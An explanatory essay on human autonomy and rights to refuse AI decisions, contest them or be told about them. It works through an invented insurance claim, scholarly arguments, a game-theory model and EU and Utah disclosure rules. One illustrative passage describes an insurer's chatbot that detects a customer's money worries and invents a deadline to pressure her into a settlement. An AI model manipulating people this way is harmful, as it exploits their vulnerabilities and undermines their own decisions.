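# Human autonomy and the right to choose whether to interact with AI

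## Human autonomy, and what there is to choose

Human autonomy is a person's capacity and opportunity to direct their life by their own values and decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on it because companies and public bodies now use AI systems to answer enquiries, screen job applicants, advise doctors and decide who receives a loan or a benefit, often without asking the people concerned. Legislators and writers of ethics guidelines have responded by demanding that people know when a machine is involved, that they be able to deal with a person instead, and that people stay in control of what the machine does.

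### One claim, three choices

In an invented case, a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen and she claims €4,000 from her insurer (all figures are illustrative). She opens the insurer's app to ask about the claim, and a chatbot answers. A second AI system reads her claim, policy and photographs, and approves €1,500. The chatbot then offers to handle the rest for her by booking a plumber, submitting the receipts and accepting further offers in her name, up to a limit she sets.

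She could object to one part of this without objecting to all of it. She might want to speak to a person but not care much who or what calculates the amount. Or she might be glad to type questions to a machine at midnight but think a person should decide what she is owed. She can also choose separately how far to let the assistant act for her, which is a matter of degree. She might let it book the plumber but not handle the money.

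In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, the legal scholar Shany (2025) similarly treats the wish for human contact as a separate claim from the wish not to have a machine decide one's entitlements. He places the claim to human contact in medical and psychological treatment, education, care of old or disabled people, and child-rearing, where he suggests that AI should not be the only option for people who oppose it. An insurer can easily satisfy one wish without the other. If it hires an employee to read the system's decisions out over the telephone, the customer talks to a person, but the machine has still judged her claim.

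The choices also depend on a person's relation to the system. A user operates an AI system or converses with it. A decision subject is a person about whom the system decides or advises, whether or not they use it. If the customer had posted a paper form instead of using the app, she would not have been a user, but the claims system would still have decided about her. A bystander is neither a user nor a decision subject, but the system still affects them. Here, the bystander is the downstairs neighbour, who must wait for somebody to pay for the plumber while a stain spreads across his ceiling.

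Only the user can simply stop, because closing the app ends the conversation without affecting the claim. As a decision subject, the customer could avoid the AI by withdrawing her claim, but she would also give up the insurance payment. A decision subject therefore needs the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use and answers for how it is used) to offer another way to get a decision. Her neighbour, a bystander, has nothing to withdraw from and may not know that the system exists. Bystanders usually have to rely on limits that somebody else places on the system.

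*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives a real example of a decision subject, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. She was not using an app that she could close to avoid the check. It had flagged her in error, and the mistake was discovered only because one official took the trouble to look into the result.

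Even a user's freedom to stop can be limited. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes "forced over-reliance", in which people must use a system to avoid social exclusion. The insurer's customers would be in this position if it closed its telephone line and branches, because they could stop using the chatbot only by leaving the insurer.

### Authenticity and agency

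Policy documents that call for respect for human autonomy often leave the term undefined or use it to mean different things, such as control over machines or freedom from manipulation. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) explains the disagreement by dividing autonomy into two dimensions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons be their own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency requires that the person be able to act on them, which depends on having meaningful options that make a practical difference to their life.

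Manipulation is the clearest harm to authenticity. Prunkl describes it as external influence, often covert, that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making, and notes that AI systems can find these by analysing large amounts of data. Suppose the insurer's chatbot infers from the customer's messages that she is short of cash, and tells her that the €1,500 lapses at midnight. She accepts because the chatbot made her feel rushed, even though nobody took an option away from her.

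A person can also use the same technology to influence herself. The customer might tell her assistant to hold every settlement offer for a day before she can accept it, because she knows how worry affects her decisions. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an ethical framework for AI by a European committee of experts, calls this practice "self-nudging", compares it with setting an alarm clock, and describes it as the only form of nudging that preserves autonomy. That seems too strong, since a reminder she never asked for could also serve her own aims, but self-nudging does show how AI can help a person act on her considered values.

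Prunkl's example of harm to agency, by contrast, is a racially biased algorithm that keeps people from health care. Taylor's case also fits, because she knew what she wanted and nothing had tampered with her values, but a faulty check removed the option. Prunkl adds a slower harm, in which people who routinely outsource their decisions lose the competence to decide. AI can also add options, as when a chatbot lets a customer with little English file a complete claim in her own language. Floridi and colleagues describe AI as a reservoir of "smart agency" and deny that handing something to a machine must reduce a person's own agency.

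The distinction matters in practice to deployers because a remedy for one dimension may do nothing for the other. If a human claims handler makes the decision instead, the chatbot can still rush the customer. Banning false deadlines would protect her from that but would not change the machine's figure of €1,500.

Authenticity is also the harder of the two to check. Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, for whom a decision or desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. She argues that observing users' behaviour is therefore not enough, and that one has to find out whether they endorse their decisions when they have the chance to reflect. For example, a 95 per cent acceptance rate for an insurer's settlements (again illustrative) does not show that customers would stand by their decisions.

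Reflection itself can mislead when people have adjusted their wishes to fit what is available, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, give the example of an employee whose boss keeps promoting others and who comes to think the management jobs were not attractive anyway. Customers who have learnt that nobody answers the telephone may likewise say they are happy with the chatbot.

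Rubel and colleagues also distinguish local autonomy, over a particular matter, from global autonomy, over the course of a life. Their character Ali runs most of her life as she pleases, but her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. She lacks local autonomy at work but keeps her global autonomy. The insurance customer is in much the same position, and it would be an exaggeration to say that one automated decision about a kitchen stops her from governing her life. It would be less of an exaggeration if her bank, her employer and the housing office also made their decisions by machine and none of them let her deal with a person instead.

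### Deciding whether to decide

People can hand a decision to a machine without losing their autonomy. Floridi and colleagues start from medicine, where autonomy means that patients decide about their own treatment, and where the usual threat to it is a patient's lack of mental capacity. Such patients give up the decision involuntarily, whereas people who adopt AI give up some decisions willingly. Floridi and colleagues therefore seek to protect the "power to decide (whether to decide)". Under their "decide-to-delegate" model, people keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. They may cede others for a good reason, such as the machine's greater efficacy, but they must be able to take those decisions back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

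Delegation is then autonomous as long as the person chose it and can take it back. The customer meets both conditions if she reads what the assistant does, lets it spend up to, say, €500 on a plumber, and can switch it off whenever she likes. She would not meet the first if the insurer had switched the assistant on by default.

Taking back a delegated decision is harder than the autopilot example suggests. If she lets the assistant accept offers and it accepts a full and final settlement overnight, withdrawing her permission in the morning prevents further acceptances but doesn't undo that one. Floridi and colleagues ask that delegation remain overridable "in principle", but some actions are complete before anyone can override them, and a person choosing what to delegate needs to know which ones. They recognise the need for such knowledge, since they hold that people must understand how the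 AI would act in order to decide who should decide. People can also lose the power to take decisions back by not using it. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe a passive over-reliance in which people stop acting for themselves out of overconfidence, or because they are tired of managing every detail.

The model has a larger gap, which concerns whose choice counts. The insurer meets both conditions, because it decided to delegate the judging of claims to AI and can reverse that decision at any time. The customer did not make that decision and cannot reverse it. The principle "Humans should always retain the power to decide" protects her only if it refers to the person whose claim is being judged.

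Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the power to decide is unequally distributed. They ask whether people are the doctor who prescribes AI or the patient who receives it, and answer that a person can be either, depending on the circumstances. The insurance customer is both at once, because she chooses the assistant herself but the insurer chooses the claims system for her.

### Three forms of a right to a human decision

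The usual proposal for people in the patient's position is a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision*, an analysis of the law and ethics of such proposals, distinguishes three forms: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decision-making and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision.

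The right to contest places the smallest burden on the deployer. The system approves €1,500, the customer objects, and an employee with authority to change the result reviews the claim. The customer has to notice that something is wrong, object, and wait for the review with a wet kitchen. If she does nothing, the system's decision stands. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a right of this kind in the United States. They model it on due process, the legal guarantee of a fair procedure, and want it in addition to rules that govern AI systems in advance.

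With an opt-out, the customer tells the insurer before any decision that she wants a person to judge her claim, and a person does so from the start. She must know beforehand that a machine would otherwise decide, and the insurer must keep staff who can judge claims. Under the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Shany describes as now abandoned, people should be able to "opt out, where appropriate", so much depends on what counts as appropriate. A Chinese law on personal information lets people reject a decision that significantly affects their interests if a machine alone made it. This falls between the two forms, because the person can refuse the machine's authority, but only after the decision.

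Exclusion requires nothing of the individual. If the law reserved contested claims for human judgement, the customer would get a person without asking or knowing there was an alternative. A French law of 1978 applied exclusion to the courts by barring them from basing any decision that appraised a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. The Wisconsin Supreme Court went less far in 2016, when it held that judges may consider an algorithmic risk score, but not as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

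Contest binds the deployer least of the three, opt-out binds it more, and exclusion binds it most. The order changes when they are ranked by how much choice they leave the individual, because exclusion also removes the option of choosing a machine. Shany points out that people may have good reason to insist on an AI system where it does better than a human, for instance in health care. Huq recalls that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. That was a policy choice and not the exercise of a right, but exclusion likewise binds people who would have kept the machine. The opt-out comes closest of the three to the power to decide whether to decide.

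All three assume that one can tell a human decision from a machine's. *The right to human decision* warns that the line is often unclear and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. An employee who sees "€1,500, high confidence" on the screen before opening the file is a likely example of such a hybrid. Huq also finds the contrast less clear than it first appears, and proposes that claims to a human decision are about when a human becomes involved, not whether one does. Timing explains much of the difference between contest and opt-out, since the same employee may judge the same claim under either, giving a second opinion in a contest and the first opinion after an opt-out.

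The demand entered law well before it entered AI ethics. After the French statute, a European directive of 1995 required member states to create a right against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, keeps this right. Among ethics guidelines, the Asilomar principles of 2017 said that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* include a "Right to Human Determination". *The right to human decision* now lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the idea. There is less agreement on what the right involves. Huq found in 2020 that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right or clearly justified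 it, and Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that it has failed on every ground people have given for it.

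## When people should be able to refuse AI

People give several reasons for wanting to refuse AI, and they do not all support the same right. Some would justify letting people opt out before a machine decides, while others would justify only a hearing afterwards. A few would no longer apply if the machine were better.

### Self-determination

The most direct argument for a right to refuse AI is based on self-determination. People should control the matters that shape their own lives, including who or what judges their claims, loan applications or illnesses. They should therefore be able to choose a human to judge them.

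It is hard to treat the choice of judge as the person's own business. If the customer with the burst pipe opts out, an employee settles her claim under the insurer's rules, and she has no more say in how he thinks than in how the software calculates. Medicine gives self-determination great weight but draws a similar line. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue that patients have a strong claim to control what is done to their bodies, who sees their medical records and which care they receive. They find a less clear claim to control the aids that clinicians use to think, such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), patients may refuse a treatment for any reason, including distrust of the AI behind it, but it is unclear whether they may stop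 a laboratory from analysing their tissue slides with AI.

Temsah and colleagues find a closer parallel in surgery, where patients have an accepted interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part. By analogy, people have a claim to refuse AI that plays a substantial part in a decision, but little claim to refuse software that only retrieves a file.

A refusal can also contain two separate demands. The customer may want the insurer to keep her photographs out of its AI system, or she may want a human alternative, which is a service or decision that a person provides to someone who opts out. Temsah and colleagues give more weight to the demand to keep AI out, because a human alternative takes staff, time and equipment from the institution. In a consulting room the two demands can be separated, since a doctor can often carry on without the software. But if an insurer uses only the AI system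 to decide claims, keeping her photographs out of it leaves her claim undecided. She then gets nothing unless she is also entitled to a human alternative, and self-determination alone does not entitle her to one.

In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat shares Prunkl's worry that people who stop making decisions get out of practice. This is a good reason for the customer to decide for herself whether to accept an offer instead of leaving it to her assistant. It is a weaker objection to the claims system, because she never judged claims herself and the people losing practice are the insurer's staff.

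### Dignity, a hearing and human contact

Arguments from dignity concern what it means to be judged by a machine. Shany argues in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that the power to decide someone's fate puts the decider above that person, so giving this power to machines suggests, at least to some people, that machines rank above human beings. Letting people opt out, or challenge the decision before another person, would reaffirm their standing.

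But the insurer holds the power here, and the claims system is its tool, much as a printed table of payouts would be. Few customers would feel outranked by a table. The comparison fails when nobody at the insurer can or will change the system's result, because the customer then has no one to appeal to.

That points to a claim to be heard, which is easier to defend. A decision about a person should be open to relevant facts that only she can supply. A system with fixed inputs cannot take in a fact that its designers did not foresee, so she should be able to put it to someone who can. Suppose the customer's floorboards warped a week after she sent the photographs. A current chatbot could read her message about this, so taking in unexpected facts may no longer be the obstacle. It matters more whether the message can change the €1,500. If it cannot, she needs a person with authority to change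 it. But she needs that person once the new fact has come up, which supports a right to contest the decision more than a right to opt out of AI.

Shany makes a separate argument for human contact that applies even when no decision is being made. At its best, contact between people brings empathy, compassion, humour and friendship. Dignity requires treating people as individuals whose well-being and flourishing matter, and some people find it dehumanising to deal with a computer rather than a person. So in important settings, such as nursing or teaching, people may have a claim to deal with a human being. He adds that telling people about an AI system may be pointless if they cannot then ask for a person.

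The argument depends heavily on the qualifier "at its best". A call-centre agent who reads from a script and has four minutes per call offers little empathy. Shany excludes trivial interactions, such as film recommendations, and grants that many people may prefer AI. The argument is strongest where human contact is part of what the person came for. A nurse's company is part of being cared for, but contact matters less to a customer who rings to ask for a form. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026) describes a proposed EU Charter for Digital Patients' Rights that likewise lists a right to meaningful human contact separately from a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

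### Distrust, and refusal in medicine

People can also reasonably refuse to rely on an AI's judgement for something important when nobody has shown that it is reliable for people like them. Temsah and colleagues apply this to patients from groups that are poorly represented in the data used to develop a model. Their refusal may be a rational response to missing evidence rather than a dislike of innovation.

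Opacity alone would not justify the refusal, because human minds are opaque too, as the legal scholar Aziz Huq points out in *A Right to a Human Decision*. The insurance customer probably knows no more about the handlers' error rate than about the machine's. Her distrust is a reason to prefer whichever has better evidence of accuracy, and it should fade if the insurer publishes convincing test results for claims like hers. Similarly, a patient who objects because the hospital sends her records to an outside company may have no objection to a system that keeps them in the building.

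The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued for a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (2024) describes a version of this right from bioethics that would, in some circumstances, let patients refuse both procedures based on AI-aided decisions and more fully automated care, such as AI cardiac monitoring. According to the paper, neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly grants such a right.

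One argument for a right to refuse AI starts from the accepted medical rule that a competent patient may refuse treatment for any reason. Diagnosis and planning determine which treatment she receives so, by extension, she should be able to refuse AI in those steps too. But a right to refuse the treatment on offer does not include a right to a different one. If a patient turns down radiotherapy because software planned it, her refusal does not oblige the hospital to plan it by hand. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) accepts the ethical basis for refusal but holds that the right is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025), had the same concern, and one asked what would happen if AI became standard and humans lost the skill to read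 scans. The medical example still gives some support to a general right to refuse AI, because patients bear most of the consequences of their own refusals.

### Huq's case against a general right

Huq asks whether people should have a general right to have a person, rather than a machine, decide when the state gives them benefits or imposes burdens on them. He examines four kinds of justification for such a right and rejects them all. He considers "autonomy" and "dignity" too vague to settle anything without a fuller theory of what they mean.

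Many people would first try to justify a right to refuse AI on grounds of accuracy. American courts judge a procedure's accuracy over many cases and do not guarantee a correct result in each. Huq argues that, by this standard, machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence defendants which estimated that using a model instead of judges could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 per cent, though he notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict individual violence. He also takes seriously the risk that errors may fall more heavily on one racial group, but returning to less accurate humans could keep that imbalance and add more errors.

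The strength of this argument depends on how good the machine is, and Huq himself says that many tools governments now use are highly flawed. Human and machine judgment can also be combined, so the choice is not only between an average human and an average machine. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points to systems that reject their own low-confidence outputs and pass those cases to a person, who may be able to weigh additional information. It calls this research underdeveloped. If it succeeds, the combination could outperform either alone, but customers would get a human based on the machine's confidence in its output rather than on their own request.

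Huq next asks whether people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them even when doing so does not change the outcome. He reads the right of American defendants to choose their own lawyer as protecting the choice of a representative, rather than an interest in taking part. He also denies that a human decider necessarily shows more respect. An official who ranks people in a hurry may air their faults or take a dislike to them, whereas users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. People may hope that a human will show mercy, but nobody has a right to it. He suspects that what remains is little more than an "aesthetic preference" about how one deals with the state.

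He admits that he has no complete answer to the view that the state earns its citizens' allegiance by letting them take part. He also overlooks that some people find it humiliating to deal with officials and others with machines, and that an opt-out lets each person avoid the worse experience without anyone having to settle which is worse on average.

The case for participation is stronger when it can change the outcome. Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance to an error that a conversation could have exposed. Huq responds that the right to appeal would also be open to applicants whom the machine rightly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors to distinguish them from the wrongly refused Catherine Taylors. Wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. A reviewer who cannot reliably tell the two groups apart will reverse correct refusals along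 with wrong ones and make new errors, and a mistaken award may use up money that a needier person would have received. Huq also doubts that new facts often matter where the law fixes in advance which facts count. If the system lacks a relevant fact, he would rather improve its data for everyone.

A fixed list of relevant facts helps only if the facts on file are correct. Taylor's file was wrong, and better data for next year's applicants would not have gotten her housing. Still, her case supports a right to contest decisions more clearly than a right to opt out, because she would have had to foresee the error to benefit from opting out.

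The third kind of justification is that a decision should rest on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that officials make many decisions without stating reasons, such as when they stop someone in the street, and that designers build reasons into an algorithm when they choose its aims and data. On individual treatment, Huq argues that people already accept rules based on facts about whole populations, such as seat belt laws.

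Huq does find a real distinction between statistical and individual evidence about past conduct. He gives the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because they can see it. If the screen were another colour, the owner would still believe it was blue, but the friend would not. Statistical evidence is like the owner's belief, because it would be the same whatever the person had done, so penalties based on it do not deter. Huq thinks this distinction cannot justify a general right, since the state mostly uses machine learning for predictions and machines can use individual evidence too. He adds that the interest in deterrence belongs to the state.

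But the person a system accuses has her own interest. Suppose the insurer's system rejects her claim as fraudulent because customers with similar postcodes and payment histories often cheat. It would have made the same accusation if she were honest, and she can object to that regardless of its effect on deterrence. Evidence about her own pipe would answer part of her objection, even if a machine examined it. Huq also accepts that machines may be unsuited to decisions that mainly serve to assign blame, so by his own reasoning an accusation of fraud is a good candidate for a human decision.

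The remaining justification is harm to people other than the subject of the decision. Automation makes power easier to use, so a state may use it more, for instance in drone strikes. People may trust machines too readily, and machine learning favours organisations that already have data and influence. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals exercising a right one at a time could relieve them. He prefers audits and direct action against concentrated power.

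Bhorat raises the harm of depending on technology that can fail, which individual choice might reduce. An insurer that keeps enough trained handlers for people who opt out can also keep working when its system breaks down. But directly requiring insurers to keep a reserve of handlers would be more dependable than letting the number rise and fall with demand, which is close to Huq's point.

Huq still accepts limits on automation, based on what machines do badly: questions of cause, ethical judgements, and cases with too little data or nothing suitable to measure. Elsewhere he tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that avoids flawed training data and meets the common standards of its industry. He was writing in 2020 about tools that predict from historical data, and limits based on machines' weaknesses change as the technology does.

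### Better decisions and duties to automate

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese draws on Huq's article to argue that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He expects that some will eventually claim a right to a machine decision, since overloaded agencies can leave people waiting years for a human one. He reports that customers who have used the automated tool for settling disputes on the online marketplace eBay are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute.

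Those customers give eBay a reason to offer automation, but not a reason to withhold the alternative from everyone else. A right to the better decision also requires someone to establish which decision is better. If the insurer makes the comparison, using its own data and definition of an error, the customer has to take its word. An opt-out protects her while the evidence is missing or disputed.

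Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that where AI outperforms people, there should be a right to demand it and a duty to deploy it, and in some circumstances a ban on human intervention. She complains that debates about AI dwell on its failures without comparing them with human ones. She would compare AI and people on current performance, access, opacity, the detection of failures, prospects for improvement and liability. Her best example is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control. She also cites an official estimate that human error causes 94 per cent of serious road crashes, but that figure does not show how many of these crashes driverless vehicles would avoid, or what new ones they would cause.

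A pilot who insisted on flying by hand at that distance would endanger everyone on both aircraft. Lobel's argument for a duty to automate is convincing for risks like this, which fall on people who did not choose them. She extends it to patients who, in experiments, were willing to give up better care to have a human decide, and she treats their preference as irrational and something the law should help correct. But a patient who knows she is giving up better care, and accepts that for herself, does not endanger anyone else.

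Jeremias Adams-Prassl rejects the general right, but his 2026 paper on its failure calls for other mechanisms to foster human agency. He had outlined some of them in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), which argues that one rule cannot suit consumer finance, health care and employment alike. Authorities and courts have applied Article 22 of the GDPR inconsistently, and it remains unclear whether the article gives individuals a right or bans a practice. Adams-Prassl would instead ban the automation of particular decisions. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive does this by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account.

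For other decisions, Adams-Prassl proposes letting people help shape a system before it runs, challenge its individual decisions afterwards, and regularly review its overall effects.

These measures would protect many people who would never think of opting out, but they work less well for people who have no group to represent them. Workers may have a union to speak for them before their employer introduces a system, but people with burst pipes rarely form a group that could do the same. If the consultation overlooked a customer's circumstances, she could challenge the result afterwards but could not refuse the process beforehand. An opt-out would let her refuse, and it is compatible with everything else Adams-Prassl proposes.

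### Who bears the extra errors

Huq, Coglianese and Lobel all compare error rates, so it helps to work out how many errors a choice would add. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, its AI decides 4 per cent of them wrongly, and its human handlers would decide 6 per cent wrongly (all figures are illustrative). If the AI decides every claim, it makes 400 errors. If 1,000 claimants opt out, the AI makes 360 errors on the remaining 9,000 claims and the handlers make 60 on the other 1,000. The total is then 420, which is 20 more than if the AI had decided every claim.

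All 20 extra errors arise among the people who opted out, whose expected errors rise from 40 to 60. The AI processes everyone else's claims as before. But if half of the extra errors are overpayments, ten claimants receive too little and ten receive too much, and the insurer may recover the overpayments through everyone's premiums.

People who opt out may also differ from the average claimant. Those with unusual claims have more reason to want a person, and an AI trained on ordinary claims may do badly on theirs. Suppose the AI would err on 10 per cent of these 1,000 claims while still erring on 4 per cent overall. It would make 100 of its 400 errors on these claims, and the handlers would make 60, so the opt-out would prevent 40 errors. Huq would object that the people who choose a human may simply be the confident ones, and the insurer should check. It cannot run its AI on claims whose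 owners have refused it, unless they agree, but it can test both methods on similar old claims.

Even if the handlers are worse on her kind of claim, the customer may reasonably accept a 6 per cent risk of error instead of 4 per cent to explain her kitchen claim to a person. Many respondents to the PEG-AI survey would let patients reject AI even when the refusal was unwise. One compared such patients to opponents of vaccines, who might make their own care worse. The comparison also shows a limit to this permission, since someone who declines a vaccine may infect others.

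A person may accept a worse decision for herself if she knows roughly how much worse it is, nobody has pressured her into it, and she bears most of the consequences. A defendant seeking release before trial does not meet the last condition, because a wrong release endangers other people. An applicant for a benefit with a fixed budget does not meet it either, because a mistaken award leaves less for the next applicant.

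### Refusing to deal with someone else's AI

Refusal can also affect which AI other people use. If enough people decline to deal with an aggressive negotiating agent, its owner has a reason to replace it. Ao and Wu (2026) study this pressure with game theory in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, everyone has an AI agent and may refuse encounters with other people's agents.

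Strangers meet in pairs, and their AI agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both sides do well if both cooperate but each can gain by defecting. Each side gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. A share x of the population are conditional cooperators, who get an extra satisfaction b from mutual cooperation and therefore prefer to cooperate with anyone they expect to do the same. The rest are selfish. People can see which AI a stranger has chosen but not which type of person the stranger is. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect.

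When people have no right to refuse AI, moral AI helps at first. With Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3, people without AI agents can sustain cooperation only if at least half of them are cooperators. Once moral AI is available, some cooperators adopt it whenever the share of cooperators, x, exceeds (P − S)/(R + b − S) = 1/6, because other cooperators can see their commitment and cooperate in return. Selfish people keep using unconstrained AI and exploit those who adopt moral AI. The model assumes that types who earn more become more common over time, so the share of cooperators shrinks towards one-sixth and the use of moral AI falls to zero.

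Ao and Wu then let either side decline after seeing the other's AI, in which case both receive o, a payoff between S and R. In one equilibrium (a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own), everyone uses moral AI and declines anyone who does not. Selfish people use moral AI too, because one who switched to an unconstrained AI would find no partner and receive o instead of R. Both types earn the same, so cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage. Nobody has to refuse, because the expectation of refusal is enough to keep selfish people from switching.

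In other equilibria, selfish people still come out ahead. If o is at least as large as P, these exist whenever x exceeds (o − S)/(R + b − S). If declining is worth 2, for example, the threshold is one-third. All the selfish people and some cooperators can then use unconstrained AI, with cooperators making up a third of its users, while the other cooperators use moral AI. A committed cooperator who meets an unconstrained user has a one-third chance of mutual cooperation, worth 6 to her with the extra satisfaction, and otherwise gets nothing. On average that is worth 2, the same as declining, so she may accept, and the option to refuse then does not protect her. Without the extra satisfaction, her average payoff from these encounters is only 1, while every selfish person she meets gets 5.

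When o, the value of walking away, lies between S and P, selfish people can also gain an advantage at some shares of cooperators below one-sixth, where nobody would have adopted moral AI in the original model. If o is lower than S, being exploited is still better than declining, so the right to refuse changes nothing.

Ao and Wu offer no data on how people behave, and their equal pairs poorly represent a customer and her insurer. A large insurer loses little when one customer walks away. She would also need to see what kind of AI the insurer uses, which the model mostly assumes she can. But if her own assistant negotiates with the insurer's agent, the result about walking away applies to her directly. Her threat to break off talks is weak if doing so would leave her with a water-damaged kitchen and no payout.

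### When a deployer owes people a choice

A deployer, or someone judging one, can put five questions to each use of AI:

1. How much could the person lose, in money, health, liberty or reputation?
2. Can the person avoid the service, or get it elsewhere, without serious loss?
3. Does the AI replace a person's judgement, a person's company or only a routine calculation?
4. What would a refusal cost other people in errors, delay or money?
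5. Can the deployer separate the AI from the rest of the service and provide a competent person instead?

People have a strong claim to refuse AI when the stakes are high and they cannot avoid the service. Taylor could not get her housing assistance from a competitor, whereas someone who dislikes automated film recommendations can ignore them. The kind of alternative that would help depends on what the AI replaces. A lonely patient needs company, and a claimant needs someone with the authority to judge their case. If a computer adds up a customer's insurance premium, the customer only needs the total to be correct.

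Burdens on others can outweigh even a strong claim to refuse AI, as they do in the pilot's case. The deployer should have to show what those burdens are, because every human alternative costs money and a general complaint about expense would rule out all of them. The deployer also should not be excused by a lack of staff that it caused. If the insurer dismissed its last claims handler in spring, it cannot fairly argue in autumn that it has nobody to judge claims. A hospital whose AI performs an analysis that no human could ever do is in a different position, because it did not cause the lack of a human alternative.

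A deployer therefore owes people a choice about whether to use AI when the stakes are high, the service is hard to avoid and AI replaces human judgement or company. The exceptions are when refusal would seriously harm others or no competent person could do the task. Even then, people should be able to have a person with authority reconsider the result, because they may have information that the system lacks.

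The answers favour an opt-out for the €4,000 claim. The sum matters to the customer, she cannot change insurers after the pipe has burst, the system replaces a handler's judgement, and an opt-out would cost others little. Customers should also be able to refuse the chatbot if the insurer has closed its other channels, though a conversation with a person would be enough. An automatic check for duplicate invoices does not need an opt-out. For an accusation of fraud, an opt-out is not enough, because people who do not know they are under suspicion cannot ask for a person in time. The insurer should have a person make that decision by default.

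The answers can also change over time for the same service. Suppose a flood brings in 10,000 claims in a week, 1,000 claimants ask for a person, and the insurer has 20 handlers who can each decide five claims a day. The last of the 1,000 would wait ten working days, and so might people with collapsed ceilings whose claims the AI cannot judge. The insurer could fairly suspend the opt-out for small claims, letting the AI pay them at once, and reserve its handlers for the large ones, provided that anyone who disputes a payment can still reach a person and that the opt-out returns once the backlog clears.

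## Telling people about AI and getting valid consent

Customers cannot opt out of an AI system if they do not know it is being used. A deployer that owes people a choice must therefore first tell them that they are dealing with an AI system or that it uses one on their case. This disclosure is not enough for consent, because a customer who reads that a chatbot is answering her has not been asked to agree.

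### What the disclosure rules require

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. An insurer that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand is therefore both the provider and the deployer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Providers of older systems have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but that grace period does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

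Under European Commission guidelines (2026), providers must tell people explicitly, no later than the first interaction, that the other party is not human. They may choose any medium that suits the conversation. A chatbot can open with a plain sentence, while a telephone system should say aloud at the start that it is AI, because a distinctive tone is not enough by itself. A clause in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, a general line such as "Services on this website use AI", and the word "assistant" are also not enough by themselves. For example, an insurer that introduces its chatbot as "Emma, your claims assistant" has not told the customer that Emma is AI.

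One prominent notice usually suffices, but the guidelines call for reminders where people are more easily misled, such as in insurance and complaints handling. The system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. An AI agent that deals with other people should also say whom it is acting for. For example, when a customer's assistant calls a plumber, it should say that it is an AI calling on the customer's behalf. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission would limit this to cases that leave almost no doubt, and it warns that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one.

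The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter requires a business to tell a consumer that she is interacting with generative AI only if she asks a "clear and unambiguous" question. The rule is stricter for occupations that require a licence or certificate and are regulated by the state's Department of Commerce. People in these occupations must disclose the use of AI without being asked if it collects sensitive information, such as health or financial data, or gives personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. They must do so aloud at the start of a spoken interaction and in writing before a written one. A business is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout, so the simplest way to comply is to disclose without being asked.

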